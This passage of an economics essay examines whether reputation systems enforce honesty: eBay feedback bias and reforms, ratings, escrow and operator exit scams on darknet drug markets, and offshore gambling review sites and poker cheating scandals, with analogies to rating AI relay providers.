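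About 98% of the ratings in this example are positive, although by the model's estimate more than a fifth of the buyers were unhappy. Most furious buyers spoke up, but there were so few of them that the true share could be anywhere from about 52% to 97%. Mildly disappointed buyers rarely spoke up. Nobody asked the buyers how they felt, so the estimate of unhappy buyers depends on the model's assumptions. If it is roughly right, a seller could give slightly poor service for a long time with almost no effect on its score.

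Another reason for silence was that sellers could rate buyers too, and many eBay members worried about revenge. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that sellers gave a negative rating to 19.4% of buyers who had just posted a neutral or negative one, compared with 1.2% of buyers overall. Some of these sales had simply gone wrong in a way that annoyed both sides, as when a parcel is lost in the post.

Dellarocas and Wood compared how often buyers complained before and after the seller had posted a positive rating, which left the seller no way to retaliate. Very dissatisfied buyers complained about two and a half times as often afterwards, which suggests that fear of retaliation had been suppressing their complaints. Mildly dissatisfied buyers complained little more than a third as often, apparently because they felt they owed the seller a favour.

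Scores can also drift upwards over the years. Filippas, Horton and Golden argue in *Reputation Inflation* that raters don't want to harm the person they are rating, so they give a mark that will look above average. That raises the average, and the next rater has to go higher to be kind. If nearly everyone has top marks, a good mark looks like criticism, and the scale barely separates excellent sellers from adequate ones.

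Biased ratings can still inform a reader who knows how they are biased. If satisfied customers nearly always leave a perfect score, a seller with 97% positive ratings may be much worse than one with 99.5%. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of this kind of learning to eBay's records and a survey. They calculate that after 25 transactions, buyers can identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. This is encouraging for buyers who read ratings carefully, though it doesn't protect them from a seller who suddenly disappears.

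### Repairs to the system

In 2008 eBay barred sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, which removed the threat of retaliation against buyers who complained. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that buyers became significantly more satisfied after the change, but that sellers did not leave eBay at a higher rate. Most of the gain must therefore have come from existing sellers treating buyers better, so the reform reduced moral hazard more than adverse selection. Saeedi also found that the marketplace's overall quality improved after the reform.

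Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels reached a similar conclusion using small laboratory markets in *Engineering Trust* (2013). They changed how buyers and sellers exchanged feedback to make it harder to retaliate for a bad rating with another. The ratings became more accurate, and participants trusted one another more and traded more efficiently.

Jin and Kato list other remedies from the same decade. Sellers could pay an outside company to verify their identity, and eBay began to look for high-risk sellers and remove them. These measures went beyond publishing opinions. eBay controlled entry to its market, so it could do some of the screening and punishing that a regulator does elsewhere.

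Even after eBay made feedback one-sided, some buyers who asked it to intervene in a transaction posted no public warning. In October 2011, more than three years after the reform, eBay handled 44 million transactions in the United States. Buyers left negative feedback on 0.39% of them but opened a formal dispute over 1%, according to Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014). Those who posted no warning may have feared harassment or a lawsuit, or had no reason to write once eBay had settled the matter.

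The figures come from *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, in which Nosko and Tadelis treat a buyer's failure to leave a rating as evidence about the seller. Their measure, "effective percent positive", divides a seller's positive ratings by all the seller's sales, including unrated ones. Chicago Booth's *making bid for more accurate ebay seller profiles* gives the example of two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative. The usual percentage is 99% for both. But if one made 120 sales and the other 150, their effective scores are about 83% and 66%, and the second seller probably had many more disappointed buyers who left no rating.

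Nosko and Tadelis also identify a harm that a seller's own score cannot reflect. A buyer who has a bad experience may blame eBay as a whole and stop using it, so one careless seller drives away future customers of all the others. The careless seller bears only a small part of that loss, and a buyer who has left for good is no longer there to punish anyone. eBay does bear the loss, so it has a reason to care about quality even when the public ratings look excellent. In a controlled experiment, Nosko and Tadelis changed eBay's search results so that some buyers saw better sellers nearer the top, and they report that this benefited the platform.

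Dellarocas imagined a kind of "Consumer Reports" that would correct biased ratings for the public, according to the Smith School of Business' *Estimating trading risks through online feedback* (2008). An independent rating site would find this hard to do, because learning from missing ratings requires knowing how many sales took place. eBay had that number for every seller but did not publish it when Dellarocas and Wood were writing.

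## Did ratings work in darknet markets, where no contract could be enforced?

Darknet markets are websites that people reach through anonymity software such as Tor, and most of their trade is in drugs. An eBay buyer who paid and received nothing could complain to eBay or the police, but someone who buys illegal drugs online can do neither. Darknet markets are therefore closer than eBay to the case that Klein and Leffler imagined, in which customers can punish a cheat only by not buying again. Silk Road, the first large darknet market, opened in early 2011. The FBI closed it in October 2013, and dozens of others took its place.

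### How a purchase worked

*Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (Janetos and Tilly, 2017) describes how trade worked on Agora, one of the largest successors to Silk Road. Agora looked much like Amazon to a buyer.

1. A vendor paid Agora a fee of about $500, opened an account under a pseudonym and listed drugs for sale.
2. A buyer compared listings, which showed each vendor's rating and number of sales, along with reviews from earlier customers.
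3. The buyer moved bitcoin into an account on the site and placed an order, and Agora held the price in escrow.
4. The vendor received a postal address and sent the drugs by ordinary mail, usually in disguised packaging.
5. When the parcel arrived, the buyer told Agora, which then paid the vendor. If the buyer did nothing, the vendor got the money automatically after several weeks. A buyer who objected in time could ask Agora to mediate, though Janetos and Tilly saw no instance of this and believe it was rare.
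6. The buyer could leave a score from 0 to 5 and a comment.

Some vendors refused escrow and required buyers to "finalise early", which meant releasing the money before the drugs arrived.

Vendors also had to post a public encryption key, which buyers used to scramble their delivery addresses. Only the vendor held the matching private key needed to unscramble them. Vendors could also prove who they were on another site, because nobody else could read messages scrambled with their public key.

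An encryption key shows that two accounts belong to the same vendor, but not that the vendor is honest, and a dishonest vendor can make a new key for free. This may partly explain why Balakrishnan and Grinberg (2025), in *How Cybersecurity Behaviors affect the Success of Darknet Drug Vendors*, found that mentioning encryption in listings did not by itself make Agora vendors more successful.

### Most parcels arrived

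*The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2017) has the largest collection of darknet ratings, covering more than 1.5 million drug sales on five markets. Buyers rated 94.5% to 96.9% of sales as positive and 1.2% to 2.9% as negative, depending on the market. Complaints were more common than on eBay, but remarkably rare for a trade in which neither side could go to court.

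Some unhappy buyers probably kept quiet, as some did on eBay. Darknet buyers also had a new reason to keep quiet, because the vendor knew where they lived. Eschenbaum and Liebert suggest that fear of retaliation may have pushed ratings up further.

*Scamming and the Reputation of Drug Dealers on Darknet Markets* (Espinosa 2019) gives a less favorable estimate. Espinosa studied every offer on Hansa, then the second-largest market, on one day in March 2017. For three types of drugs, he estimated that a randomly chosen seller would send the goods with an average probability of just over 83%, so about one order in six might never have been sent. But buyers don't choose at random, and if they used the ratings to avoid the worst sellers, a market could have many dishonest vendors and still have few disappointed customers.

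Bhaskar and colleagues also sorted 32,574 negative ratings by the buyer's complaint. About 60% concerned delivery, 29% scams and only 7% the quality of the drugs. The researchers take the low share of complaints about quality as a sign that quality was good. It could also mean that buyers, like eBay's card collectors, had trouble judging quality. A buyer with a cheap set of scales can tell whether a parcel is short, but would need a laboratory to learn exactly how pure a drug is or what the vendor mixed into it.

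Sales of ecstasy pills suggest that ratings did not reflect quality that buyers couldn't easily check. Eschenbaum and Liebert excluded the pills from their study of prices partly because, they write, sellers generally exaggerated the dose. Yet MDMA, the drug in those pills, had the highest average rating of the four drugs that Janetos and Tilly studied on Agora, at 4.97 out of 5. Other claims were even harder to check. According to Nautilus' *How Darknet Sellers Build Trust*, vendors advertised drugs as "fair trade" or "organic", and one promised that buyers of his opium were supporting farmers in Guatemala rather than financing violent cartels.

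Bhaskar and colleagues compare online ratings with records of drugs that undercover police bought on American streets and sent to a laboratory. About 8% of the street heroin purchases and 7% of the cocaine purchases were rip-offs, whereas online buyers gave negative ratings to 1% to 4% of their purchases of these drugs. The comparison can't show how much better the online drugs were, because the street figures come from laboratory tests and the online figures from customers' opinions. The FBI's test purchases on Silk Road are more convincing evidence, since they showed "high purity levels", according to Nautilus.

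Bad ratings reduced vendors' sales. Bhaskar and colleagues found that if 10% of a vendor's ratings in one month were negative, sales were about 20% lower the next month. Vendors with poor records were also more likely to leave the market.

Vendors could also get bad ratings for other people's failures. In February 2014 hackers stole bitcoin worth about $2.6 million from Silk Road 2.0, a successor to the original site. The share of its drug sales with negative ratings rose from 0.9% in January to 2.1% in July. Buyers could not rate the site itself, so some who were angry at it may have given their vendors negative ratings instead.

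### What Evolution's vendors lost

Evolution was the largest darknet market in early 2015 and had a reputation for stability and professionalism. In mid-March its administrators stopped letting users withdraw bitcoin and blamed technical difficulties. Traders on discussion forums took two or three days to realise what was happening. Within a week the site was offline, and the administrators had disappeared with the money in users' accounts and in escrow.

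Eschenbaum and Liebert put the loss at Evolution at about 130,000 bitcoin, worth $34 million at the time. Bhaskar and colleagues cite a press estimate of more than $12 million. Evolution's weekly sales were a little over $4 million, so by the higher estimate it would have held about eight weeks of sales. That seems like a lot for an escrow system that usually released money within a few weeks, although many users also left spare money in their accounts.

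The theft created something close to an experiment on what a rating is worth, because Evolution's vendors lost their ratings overnight through no choice of their own. Eschenbaum and Liebert, whose estimate of a new seller's dues comes from this episode, used encryption keys to identify the vendors who reopened on Agora. They compared changes in those vendors' prices with changes in the prices of vendors who had been on Agora all along. They tracked each item separately, such as one vendor's ten-gram bag of cannabis, so lasting differences in quality between vendors couldn't distort the result.

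Before the theft, the largest group of these vendors had ratings of at least 99.5 out of 100. In the month after it, the most common rating among them was between 93 and 93.5, which put them in the bottom 15% of the market. Their prices fell gradually, by up to 9% on average, and were lowest after seven to nine weeks. Cocaine vendors' prices fell the most, by about 13%. By the thirteenth week the gap had closed.

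The two economists also estimated that a 1% higher rating raises the price by about 1%. A vendor who charged $100 could therefore charge about $107 if their rating rose 7%, from 93 to 99.5. At the vendors' usual volume of sales, being known as a good seller instead of an unproven one was worth about $1,650 a week.

The 1% estimate just misses the usual standard for statistical significance, and the estimates for individual drugs are even less precise. The evidence for the fall in prices is stronger, and the fall is close to the 8.1% extra that eBay buyers would pay a dealer with an established reputation for a postcard. Although postcards and cocaine are hard to compare, a good reputation doesn't seem to be vastly more valuable where courts can't enforce contracts.

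The estimate also assumes that moving to Agora affected prices only by wiping out the ratings. The sudden arrival of many new sellers would not violate this assumption, because it would also affect Agora's existing vendors, but the loss of regular customers might. A vendor who lost regulars in the move could have cut prices to attract new customers, whatever the vendor's rating. Eschenbaum and Liebert reply that the vendors' sales did not grow faster after the move, though they might have if the vendors had been using discounts to gain market share. But discounts that only replaced lost customers would also leave sales growing at their old rate.

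The timing also makes the discount hard to explain as buyers simply reacting to the score. Ratings dropped at once and then began to recover, so the discount should have been largest in the first weeks, but prices kept falling for about two months. Vendors may have been slow to learn what they could charge under their new accounts.

Only about a tenth of Evolution's vendors moved to Agora, and most of those had been highly rated. The results therefore show what good vendors lost but provide little evidence about ordinary or bad ones. Some of the other vendors kept selling. Bhaskar and colleagues found that in the five weeks after the theft, two smaller markets gained about 5,000 drug listings each, while Agora grew only modestly. Vendors who chose Agora may have been unusual in ways that affected their prices.

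Vendors can also carry their reputation from one market to another, as Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter (2020) found in *Reputation transferability across contexts*, a study of vendors who migrated. If some buyers recognised Evolution's vendors by their keys, the fall in prices understates the cost of losing a reputation completely.

### Why simpler studies find almost no effect

Using the same data, Eschenbaum and Liebert also tried the more usual method of checking whether sellers with higher ratings charged more. Across the whole sample, a 1% higher rating went with a price only 0.006% higher. This method is flawed because prices can also affect ratings. Buyers who pay more may expect more and rate the vendor more harshly, which would hide some of the benefit of a good rating.

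Janetos and Tilly offer two more explanations, based on 572,266 reviews of 1,482 Agora vendors. The first is that buyers can learn little from a score until many people have contributed to it. A restaurant's only five-star review may come from a relative of the owner, but a restaurant with a thousand of them is probably good. Cannabis vendors at the 75th percentile of ratings charged about 1% more than those at the 25th, but the difference was about 19% among the busier half of vendors.

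The second is that vendors with low ratings tended to leave the market. Most new vendors began with a perfect score. Scores spread out as reviews arrived, then narrowed as the worst vendors left. A study of prices cannot include what those vendors would have had to charge if they had stayed, so it underestimates how much a bad rating hurts a vendor.

However, the 19% premium comes from comparing different vendors, and those with better ratings may have had better cannabis, so it doesn't show how much a vendor gains by improving a rating. When Janetos and Tilly followed the same vendors over time, a higher rating went with a slightly lower price.

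They also built a model of the market. When they removed ratings from it, sellers left as soon as they could and the market collapsed. But the model assumes that each vendor is permanently good or bad and decides only whether to leave. It therefore supports the idea that ratings reduced adverse selection, but it can't show whether they also made any particular vendor behave better.

Other research supports this. Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017) argue in *Order without Law* that markets can be orderly even when traders have neither courts nor social ties to rely on. According to a summary from NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute, they found that sellers with better records asked higher prices and sold their products faster. Honesty therefore seems to have been profitable for vendors who planned to stay in business.

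### Trusted markets ran off with the money

All these ratings were about vendors. The websites that held everyone's money had none, although users discussed them on forums and directories such as DeepDotWeb reviewed them. Bhaskar and colleagues list 88 English-language darknet markets, mostly founded between 2013 and 2015, of which 83 had closed by the time they finished the list. It records the following reasons:

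| Why the market closed | Number of markets |
|---|---|
| Operators took users' money | 37 |
| Operators closed it voluntarily | 24 |
| Hackers | 10 |
| Police | 7 |
| Unknown | 5 |

Operators thus closed about five times as many markets as the police did. Markets that lasted longer were about as likely to end with the operators taking the money. Going by the dates in the list, this happened to six of the 14 markets that stayed open for at least a year (43%) and 31 of the 69 that closed sooner (45%). The numbers are small and some of the causes are guesses, but the results fit the prediction that a long good record does little to stop a seller from taking the money.

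The honesty condition helps to explain why. If Evolution charged the 6.23% commission that Silk Road charged at first, it earned about $250,000 a week before costs. The $34 million its administrators reportedly took would then equal 136 weeks of commission, and the lower figure of $12 million would equal 48. Operators who cared only about money would have stayed only if the weekly chance of closure was below about 0.7% on the higher figure, or 2% on the lower one, but most markets didn't last a year.

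A market's operator can steal the money from everyone's orders at once, while a vendor who cheats can usually steal only the price of a few orders. The more people trust the market, the more money it holds for the operator to steal. A successful market also attracts the police. The temptation to steal and the attention from police often increase suddenly when a rival closes and its customers look for another market.

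Sheep Marketplace was a small site when the FBI shut Silk Road in October 2013. Its drug listings nearly doubled in the second half of that month, from 4,358 to 8,457, and in late November it vanished with its users' money. Abacus Market seems to have ended the same way in 2025. According to TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam Amid Increasingly Unstable Western Darknet Marketplace* (2025), it had become the largest Western darknet market that accepted bitcoin, with more than 70% of the trade on such markets in 2024. In June 2025 police seized a rival, Archetyp, and its users moved to Abacus, which had record sales of $6.3 million that month. By the end of June, Abacus users were reporting that they couldn't withdraw their money.

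Abacus's administrator blamed the new arrivals and a cyberattack. Few people believed him. Average deposits fell from $230,000 a day to $13,000, and in early July the site went offline. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, thinks the site's operators probably closed it after four years to keep their profits and avoid arrest. Vendors' ratings showed none of this. *Vendor Trust and Drug Pricing on Abacus*, a student study by Cushing and Griffin, found that more trusted vendors there charged more, as they had on earlier markets.

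TRM Labs can't rule out that the police had secretly taken over Abacus. Police now sometimes seize a market without announcing it, to collect evidence against its vendors while users assume that the operators have fled. This makes it hard to keep a fair record of market operators, because customers can go months without knowing whether an operator has fled or been arrested.

Anonymity makes it more attractive for operators to run off with users' money, since it protects them from revenge and lets them open another market under a new name. TRM Labs notes that the operators of Evolution have never been caught. But after Empire Market disappeared with its users' deposits in August 2020, US prosecutors charged two men in 2024 with operating it.

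Incognito Market's operator went further in March 2024. After blocking withdrawals, he threatened to publish users' order histories and private messages unless they paid him. American authorities arrested him two months later. Escrow could not have protected his customers from that threat, because the market held their records as well as their money. An AI relay that keeps its customers' prompts may be able to make the same threat.

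Some operators did not steal when they had the chance. After Silk Road closed, Black Market Reloaded received the same flood of customers as Sheep, but it announced that it couldn't cope and gave users time to withdraw their funds. Agora became the largest market after Evolution's theft, and when its operators closed it in August 2015 over security concerns, they returned everyone's money. Pure self-interest does not easily explain this. The operators may have had scruples, or they may have feared that angry users would help the police. Customers had no reliable way to tell in advance that Agora would pay them back and Evolution would not.

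Customers didn't abandon darknet markets after being robbed. The day before Evolution closed, the main markets had nearly 42,000 drug listings, almost half of them on Evolution. Five weeks later they had 43,622. Bhaskar and colleagues rightly call the trade resilient, but its resilience also meant that a new operator could find plenty of customers who had just lost money to the last one. Nucleus, one of the sites that grew fastest after Evolution's operators stole from its users, later became the largest market before its own operators took its users' money in 2016.

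### Remedies that few people used

The most promising technical remedy is multi-signature escrow. The buyer, the vendor and the market each hold a key, and any two of the three can release the payment, so neither the market nor the vendor can take the money alone. If the sale goes well, the buyer and vendor sign. If they disagree, the market settles the dispute by signing with one of them.

The arrangement has weak points. A market operator who also sells drugs under another name would hold two of the three keys to those sales. If the market vanishes after the drugs arrive, the buyer has little reason to sign, or may demand a discount for doing so. Even so, the operator could no longer steal everyone's payments at once.

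Bhaskar and colleagues report that hardly anyone used multi-signature escrow, possibly because of the extra trouble. The typical purchase on the markets they studied cost only £36 to £45. Few buyers would learn to manage cryptographic keys to protect that amount, although thousands of such purchases added up to a sum worth stealing. Evolution was the only one of those markets that claimed to offer multi-signature escrow. TRM Labs describes Abacus as a multi-signature market too, but it also had a central wallet for deposits, so a market can advertise the safer method and still hold a lot of money that its operators could take.

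Many traders did not even use ordinary escrow. In *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs*, Andrei, Barrera and colleagues (2023) studied 30,459 drug listings from 2015 to 2017 on AlphaBay, where escrow was the default. About 80% of the listings used it. But among similar listings from the same vendor at about the same time, those with escrow sold about five fewer items than those that required early payment, a large difference given that the average listing sold 15.

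Price does not seem to explain the difference. Once Andrei and colleagues accounted for the drug, the quantity and other details, escrow added only about 34 cents per gram, too little to distinguish from chance. They suggest that formal protection crowded out personal trust, noting that buyers left warmer comments after paying early. Buyers may also have paid early to leave the market's operators less to steal. A buyer who had dealt with the same vendor ten times might reasonably have trusted that vendor more than the people running AlphaBay. The researchers also discuss distrust of the market, but favour the crowding-out explanation.

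Vendors had their own reasons to avoid escrow, which delayed their payment. While they waited, the price of bitcoin could fall, the police could seize the site, or its operators could disappear with the money. Vendors with more repeat customers offered escrow slightly less often, presumably because those customers would buy without it.

Buyers did prefer escrow for expensive purchases, with listings above about $1,100 selling more when they offered it. This fits the honesty condition, since a vendor has more to gain by cheating on a large order. Large purchases were a small share of AlphaBay's sales but brought in 44% of its revenue. The buyers who most wanted protection from vendors therefore left some of the largest sums with the market's operators.

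Vendor bonds have a similar drawback. A vendor on AlphaBay put down a $300 deposit and could lose it by cheating, much like the entry fee for new names that Friedman and Resnick proposed. That might deter someone who planned to steal from a few small buyers and come back under another name, but not someone who could steal a $5,000 order. The market also held the bonds, so each one increased the amount its operators could steal. An independent party could hold them instead, along with a bond from the operators, but in an anonymous market that party would probably be anonymous too and could also run off with the money.

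The simplest precaution is to leave as little money as possible on the site. A buyer can deposit just enough for the next purchase, and a vendor can withdraw earnings as soon as they arrive. If everyone did this, operators would gain less by disappearing with the money. But moving money in and out is inconvenient for each user, and most of the benefit goes to others, so people tend to leave more on the site than is safe for the group. Money in escrow also has to stay on the site until the parcel arrives.

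Customers of a prepaid AI relay can also keep small balances, and they don't have to wait for goods to arrive by post. But they would need to keep their balances small before anything seemed wrong. When Abacus's users became suspicious, they cut new deposits by 94% within days but couldn't withdraw the money they had already put in.

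## Did independent rating sites discipline offshore bookmakers?

Offshore betting is a closer precedent for a site that rates AI relays than eBay or the darknet markets, because the websites that rate betting companies take no bets and hold no customers' money. An offshore bookmaker or casino accepts customers in countries where it has no licence. Like a prepaid relay, it holds their money and may refuse to give it back. Choi (2023), in *Examining the Use of Offshore Online Gambling Sites in the United States*, notes that American customers may be afraid to report a cheat to the police because they have broken gambling laws themselves.

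### Grades, blacklists, seals and complaints

Sportsbook Review gave bookmakers letter grades and blacklisted the worst. Casinomeister lists the casinos it accredits and those it calls rogue. It also runs a complaint service, Pitch-A-Bitch, which SimpCity's *How Player Forums Became the Unofficial Watchdogs of Online Casinos* counts among the forums' attempts to settle disputes. No one seems to have independently measured what either site achieved.

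AskGamblers publishes more about its results. It reviews casinos and has mediated disputes since 2009. If its staff accept a player's complaint, they contact the casino. Complaints also appear on the casino's review page and feed into a score called CasinoRank (AskGamblers, 2023). Most of this work concerns casinos, and AskGamblers reports that it recovered only $568 for sports bettors in the first quarter of 2025.

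eCOGRA, a London company founded in 2003, certifies casinos instead of ranking them. A casino that wants its "Safe and Fair" seal has to pass a review, and the casino's customers can then take disputes to eCOGRA at no extra charge. A certifier can also see records that an outside reviewer can't. In Grand Privé's *eCOGRA finishes investigation of Grand Prive Affiliates* (2010), a casino group describes giving eCOGRA's accountants full access to its books. They found 26 commissions that the group owed to websites and had failed to pay.

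These bodies could only threaten an operator abroad with the loss of customers. Some casinos evidently take that threat seriously. Track360's *Crypto Casino Reviews*, a supplier's guide for casino operators, advises them to answer complaints on AskGamblers and a similar site, Casino Guru, within 24 hours to protect their scores. But a mediator also needs the casino to respond. Casino.org's *Online Casino Complaints* page offers help with "a casino we partner with", which probably excludes many of the worst casinos.

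These services resemble Milgrom and colleagues' law merchant more than ordinary reviews do, because victims can get money back and a casino can repair its record by paying. The mediators published their own figures on how complaints fared, in AskGamblers' 2023 statement and eCOGRA's 2006 and 2014 reports.

| Mediator and period | Complaints received | Complaints taken up | Successful complaints |
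|---|---|---|---|
| eCOGRA, first half of 2006 | 265 | 147 | 31% of those taken up |
| eCOGRA, ten years to 2013 | 7,169 | 5,394 | 46% |
| eCOGRA, 2013 alone | 943 | 701 | 36% |
| AskGamblers, 2009 to mid-2023 | 73,000 | 24,000 | 75% |

AskGamblers' success rate looks much better, but the site took up only about a third of the complaints it received, and it counted cases "resolved" rather than decisions for the player. Many of the rejected complaints may have been incomplete or unfounded. eCOGRA blamed its lower success rate in 2013 partly on players who invented complaints to extract bonuses.

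Outsiders can't easily check such figures. Britain's Gambling Commission lists eCOGRA as a dispute service, but the Commission's *Performance and outcomes of ADR entities, specifically eCOGRA* states that the regulator doesn't collect information on disputes directly from the company. The Commission refers enquirers to eCOGRA's published reports.

### The $3.3 million payout that was really $3,311

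In 2025 a customer of the online casino Jackbit had trouble withdrawing winnings and complained to AskGamblers. The staff contacted Jackbit, which paid in less than two weeks. On 7 November AskGamblers (2025) announced that its complaint service had recovered $3,311,000 in this case and had returned more than $80 million to players in total. iGaming Capital's *AskGamblers complaint service surpasses 80 million in player returns since launch* repeated the story.

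Twelve days later, Jackbit and AskGamblers (2025) issued a joint correction. The player had typed three extra zeros into the complaint form, and the real amount was $3,311. If the running total included the mistake, the service hadn't yet reached $80 million.

The customer still did well, since few people would hire a foreign lawyer over $3,311. That sum was fairly ordinary for AskGamblers, which reports recovering $10,728,000 in 3,779 cases in 2025, an average of about $2,800. But nobody compared the amount on the form with the amount Jackbit paid before announcing what would have been by far the year's largest recovery. It is also unclear whether the complaint caused the payment, since Jackbit may simply have been slow to pay.

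The correction also advertised Jackbit's "100% complaint resolution rate" on AskGamblers. We can learn little from such a rate about customers who never complain. If a casino withholds winnings from 100 customers and pays only the ten who complain, it can claim a 100% resolution rate while keeping the other 90 customers' money.

Mediation may have mattered more in a larger case at Casino Guru. Affiverse's *Casino Guru's complaint service successfully mediates $1.35 million player dispute* describes a casino that suspended a player's account when the player tried to withdraw money, then paid in full after almost three months. But this is the mediator's version, and mediators have little reason to publicize their failures.

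### Did blacklists send customers elsewhere?

Choi tried to measure whether blacklists kept Americans away from offshore sites. In February 2021 he searched Google from Nevada and found 153 gambling sites without an American licence, 125 of which admitted visitors from Nevada. For each site he looked up an estimate of monthly visits from Google searches in the United States. He then searched for the site's name with the word "blacklist" and counted the review sites that had blacklisted it. On average, a site was on 7.6 blacklists, and one was on 57.

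Choi first used a regression to compare visits with 15 features of each site at once. The number of blacklists a site was on had no detectable relationship with visits (p = 0.278, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 28% of the time). Choi then used a structural equation model, which grouped related features into broader factors, such as "visibility", and left out three features, including how long the site had been in business. In this model, sites on more blacklists had fewer visits (p = 0.015). The estimate implies that sites had about 2.7% fewer visits for each additional blacklist, and about 24% fewer for ten more.

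Choi concludes that reviews with blacklists served as "informal guardians". The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because the result appears in only one of the two analyses, and that model fitted only moderately well. The study also looked at a single point in time, so it can't show that blacklisting drove visitors away. A casino that doesn't pay its customers might be blacklisted for it, but lose visitors because those customers warn their friends. Choi counted visits from Google, not deposits, and didn't check whether the blacklisted sites deserved to be listed.

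Even if the blacklists steered customers away, the study can't show that any operator behaved better as a result. A site's visibility was also far more strongly associated with visits than blacklisting was. This is partly because visibility and visits were both measured by how a site performs on Google. But visibility also included the number of websites that linked to the casino, and review pages provide such links. Reviewers might therefore send offshore casinos more customers than their blacklists keep away.

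There is very little controlled evidence on whether rating sites disciplined offshore bookmakers. Nobody seems to have run anything like the eBay postcard experiment on these bookmakers, or compared how promptly they paid before and after a rating site downgraded them. The evidence that the sites worked comes mostly from their own statistics and from individual disputes.

### Chinese gamblers who managed without rating sites

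Illegal gambling markets can also create trust in other ways. *The social order of illegal markets in cyberspace* (Lin and Wang, 2024) draws on 47 individual and 10 group interviews about online gambling in China, conducted between 2021 and early 2023 with players, operators, agents who recruit players, police officers and a prosecutor. The business had sales of 403 billion yuan in 2022, only slightly less than the state lotteries. Yet Lin and Wang don't report that rating sites played any part in keeping the business honest.

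Much of the pressure to pay came from personal ties. Agents preferred to recruit relatives and friends, and an agent had to cover any debt a client failed to pay. Players who dodged their debts got a bad reputation among their acquaintances. Operators who let players bet on credit were often rich and locally prominent, so refusing to pay winnings would have damaged their social standing as well as their business.

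Operators showed that games were fair by using results they couldn't control. For instance, an illegal lottery in mainland China copied the winning numbers of a licensed Hong Kong lottery, which any player could look up. An AI relay's customers have no public result to compare an answer with.

Strangers were harder to trust. Operators and agents used to collect their debts with threats, and sometimes with violence. After the government began a campaign against gangs in 2018, debtors could threaten to report agents to the police. Operators responded by demanding deposits, which protected them but exposed new players to operators who might keep the money. To reassure players, some operators spent heavily on their brands, which is the deposit-like spending that Klein and Leffler describe. Yabo, for example, sponsored football teams.

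Lin and Wang found many of their interviewees through acquaintances, so their sample may overrepresent people who relied on personal ties. Customers of foreign bookmakers usually have no such ties to the operator.

### How poker players caught two insiders

Customers themselves exposed the best-known cheats in online gambling. Poker players bet against one another, and the site takes a small share of each pot. Each player has to trust that nobody else can see their hidden cards.

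In August 2007 Todd Witteles, a professional poker player, lost $15,000 at Absolute Poker to a newcomer who made huge bets on weak hands and kept winning. HeraldNet's *Cheating plagues online gambling sites* (2008) reports that in September an account called Potripper won all 20 hands of a tournament's final match and collected $428,520. Marco Johnson, who finished second, asked the company for his hand histories, the records of the cards and bets in each hand, and received a 65,000-line spreadsheet.

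Nat Arem, a former auditor, wrote a program to decode the file. He and others, including Serge Ravitch, a lawyer turned professional poker player, searched it for suspicious betting. They found patterns that suggested Potripper and several other accounts could see their opponents' cards. Internet addresses in the file appeared to connect one account to Costa Rica, where the company had its main office. The players posted their findings on a forum. Absolute Poker had insisted that its software contained no account with such powers, but it admitted a breach in October and then refunded $1.6 million.

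The site had a licence from the Kahnawake Gaming Commission, which belongs to a Mohawk community near Montreal. The site's owner, a former grand chief, had helped to set up the commission. An outside firm audited licensees' software, but neither the licence nor the audits prevented the cheating. The commission later found that the cheating had lasted six weeks and that Absolute Poker had deleted some of its records, according to Card Player's *Absolute Poker Fined $500,000 for Security Breach*. The commission fined the site $500,000 and ordered two years of random audits, but refused to name the cheat.

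The cheating at UltimateBet, which had the same owner and regulator, was much worse. In early 2008 players reported an account called NioNio that had won $300,000 in a short period while rarely losing. One player calculated that such luck was about as likely as winning the Powerball lottery three days in a row. Card Player's *Kahnawake Issues Final Report on Online Poker Scandal* reports that the cheating lasted from June 2003 to December 2007 and involved 117 usernames. The company paid more than $22 million in refunds and a $1.5 million fine. It kept its licence, although an outside investigator had recommended suspending or closing the site.

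The commission credited players with exposing both cases, in a statement that Marcus reposted. Public accusations had forced a company abroad to pay, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to rate AI providers. But the investigators had detailed records and unusual skills, and their opponents were careless. Ravitch said that Potripper could have avoided suspicion by deliberately losing a few hands.

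The arithmetic supports him. Suppose two equally good players make a long series of equal bets, so each should win half. If one cheats and wins 60%, the difference stands out from luck after about 100 bets, but if the cheater wins only 51%, it takes about 10,000. A relay that secretly sends only a few requests to a cheaper model is similarly hard for its customers to detect.

### Full Tilt's missing money

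The players could detect cheating at UltimateBet because every dishonest hand left a record they could examine, but customers have no such record of missing deposits. Full Tilt Poker was one of the leading poker sites when American prosecutors pursued it in 2011. That September, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Moves to Amend Civil Complaint* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2011) alleged that the company had used players' money to pay its board members and other owners more than $440 million. *Poker Ponzi scheme* (The Christian Science Monitor) reports that by March 2011 the company owed players $390 million and had $60 million in the bank.

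That is about 15 cents for each dollar owed. A company in this position can pay every withdrawal on time as long as few customers ask at once and others keep paying in, so reviews praising its prompt payments could all be accurate. To detect the shortfall, a rating site would have needed to see the company's bank accounts and its debts to players.

Full Tilt had promised that players' accounts were protected. But its licence from Alderney, one of the Channel Islands, allowed it to mix players' money with its own if it disclosed the practice, and Casino City's *Full Tilt didn't violate license by commingling funds* (2011) reports that it did disclose it. A careful reader of the disclosure could therefore have learned that the money was at risk, but not that most of it was gone.

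The regulator also missed the shortfall, despite having legal powers that no rating site has. The Alderney Gambling Control Commission wrote that Full Tilt had concealed the shortfall from it. Its executive director said that the company had "wrongly reported to us", according to GosuGamers' *AGCC Executive*. The BBC's *Full Tilt report exonerates Alderney gambling regulator* reports that an independent review found the regulator's handling of the case "appropriate, timely and fair", but that a well-known poker player accused the regulator of failing to protect customers.

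A clean complaint record also failed to show whether players could recover their money from Purple Lounge, a smaller site. Malta's regulator ended its licence in April 2012 at the company's request, after confirming that no complaints were pending. The site closed, leaving players unable to withdraw their money, and the regulator said it could do nothing for them, according to Card Player's *Maltese Regulator Washes Hands of Purple Lounge*.

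### Licences for sale

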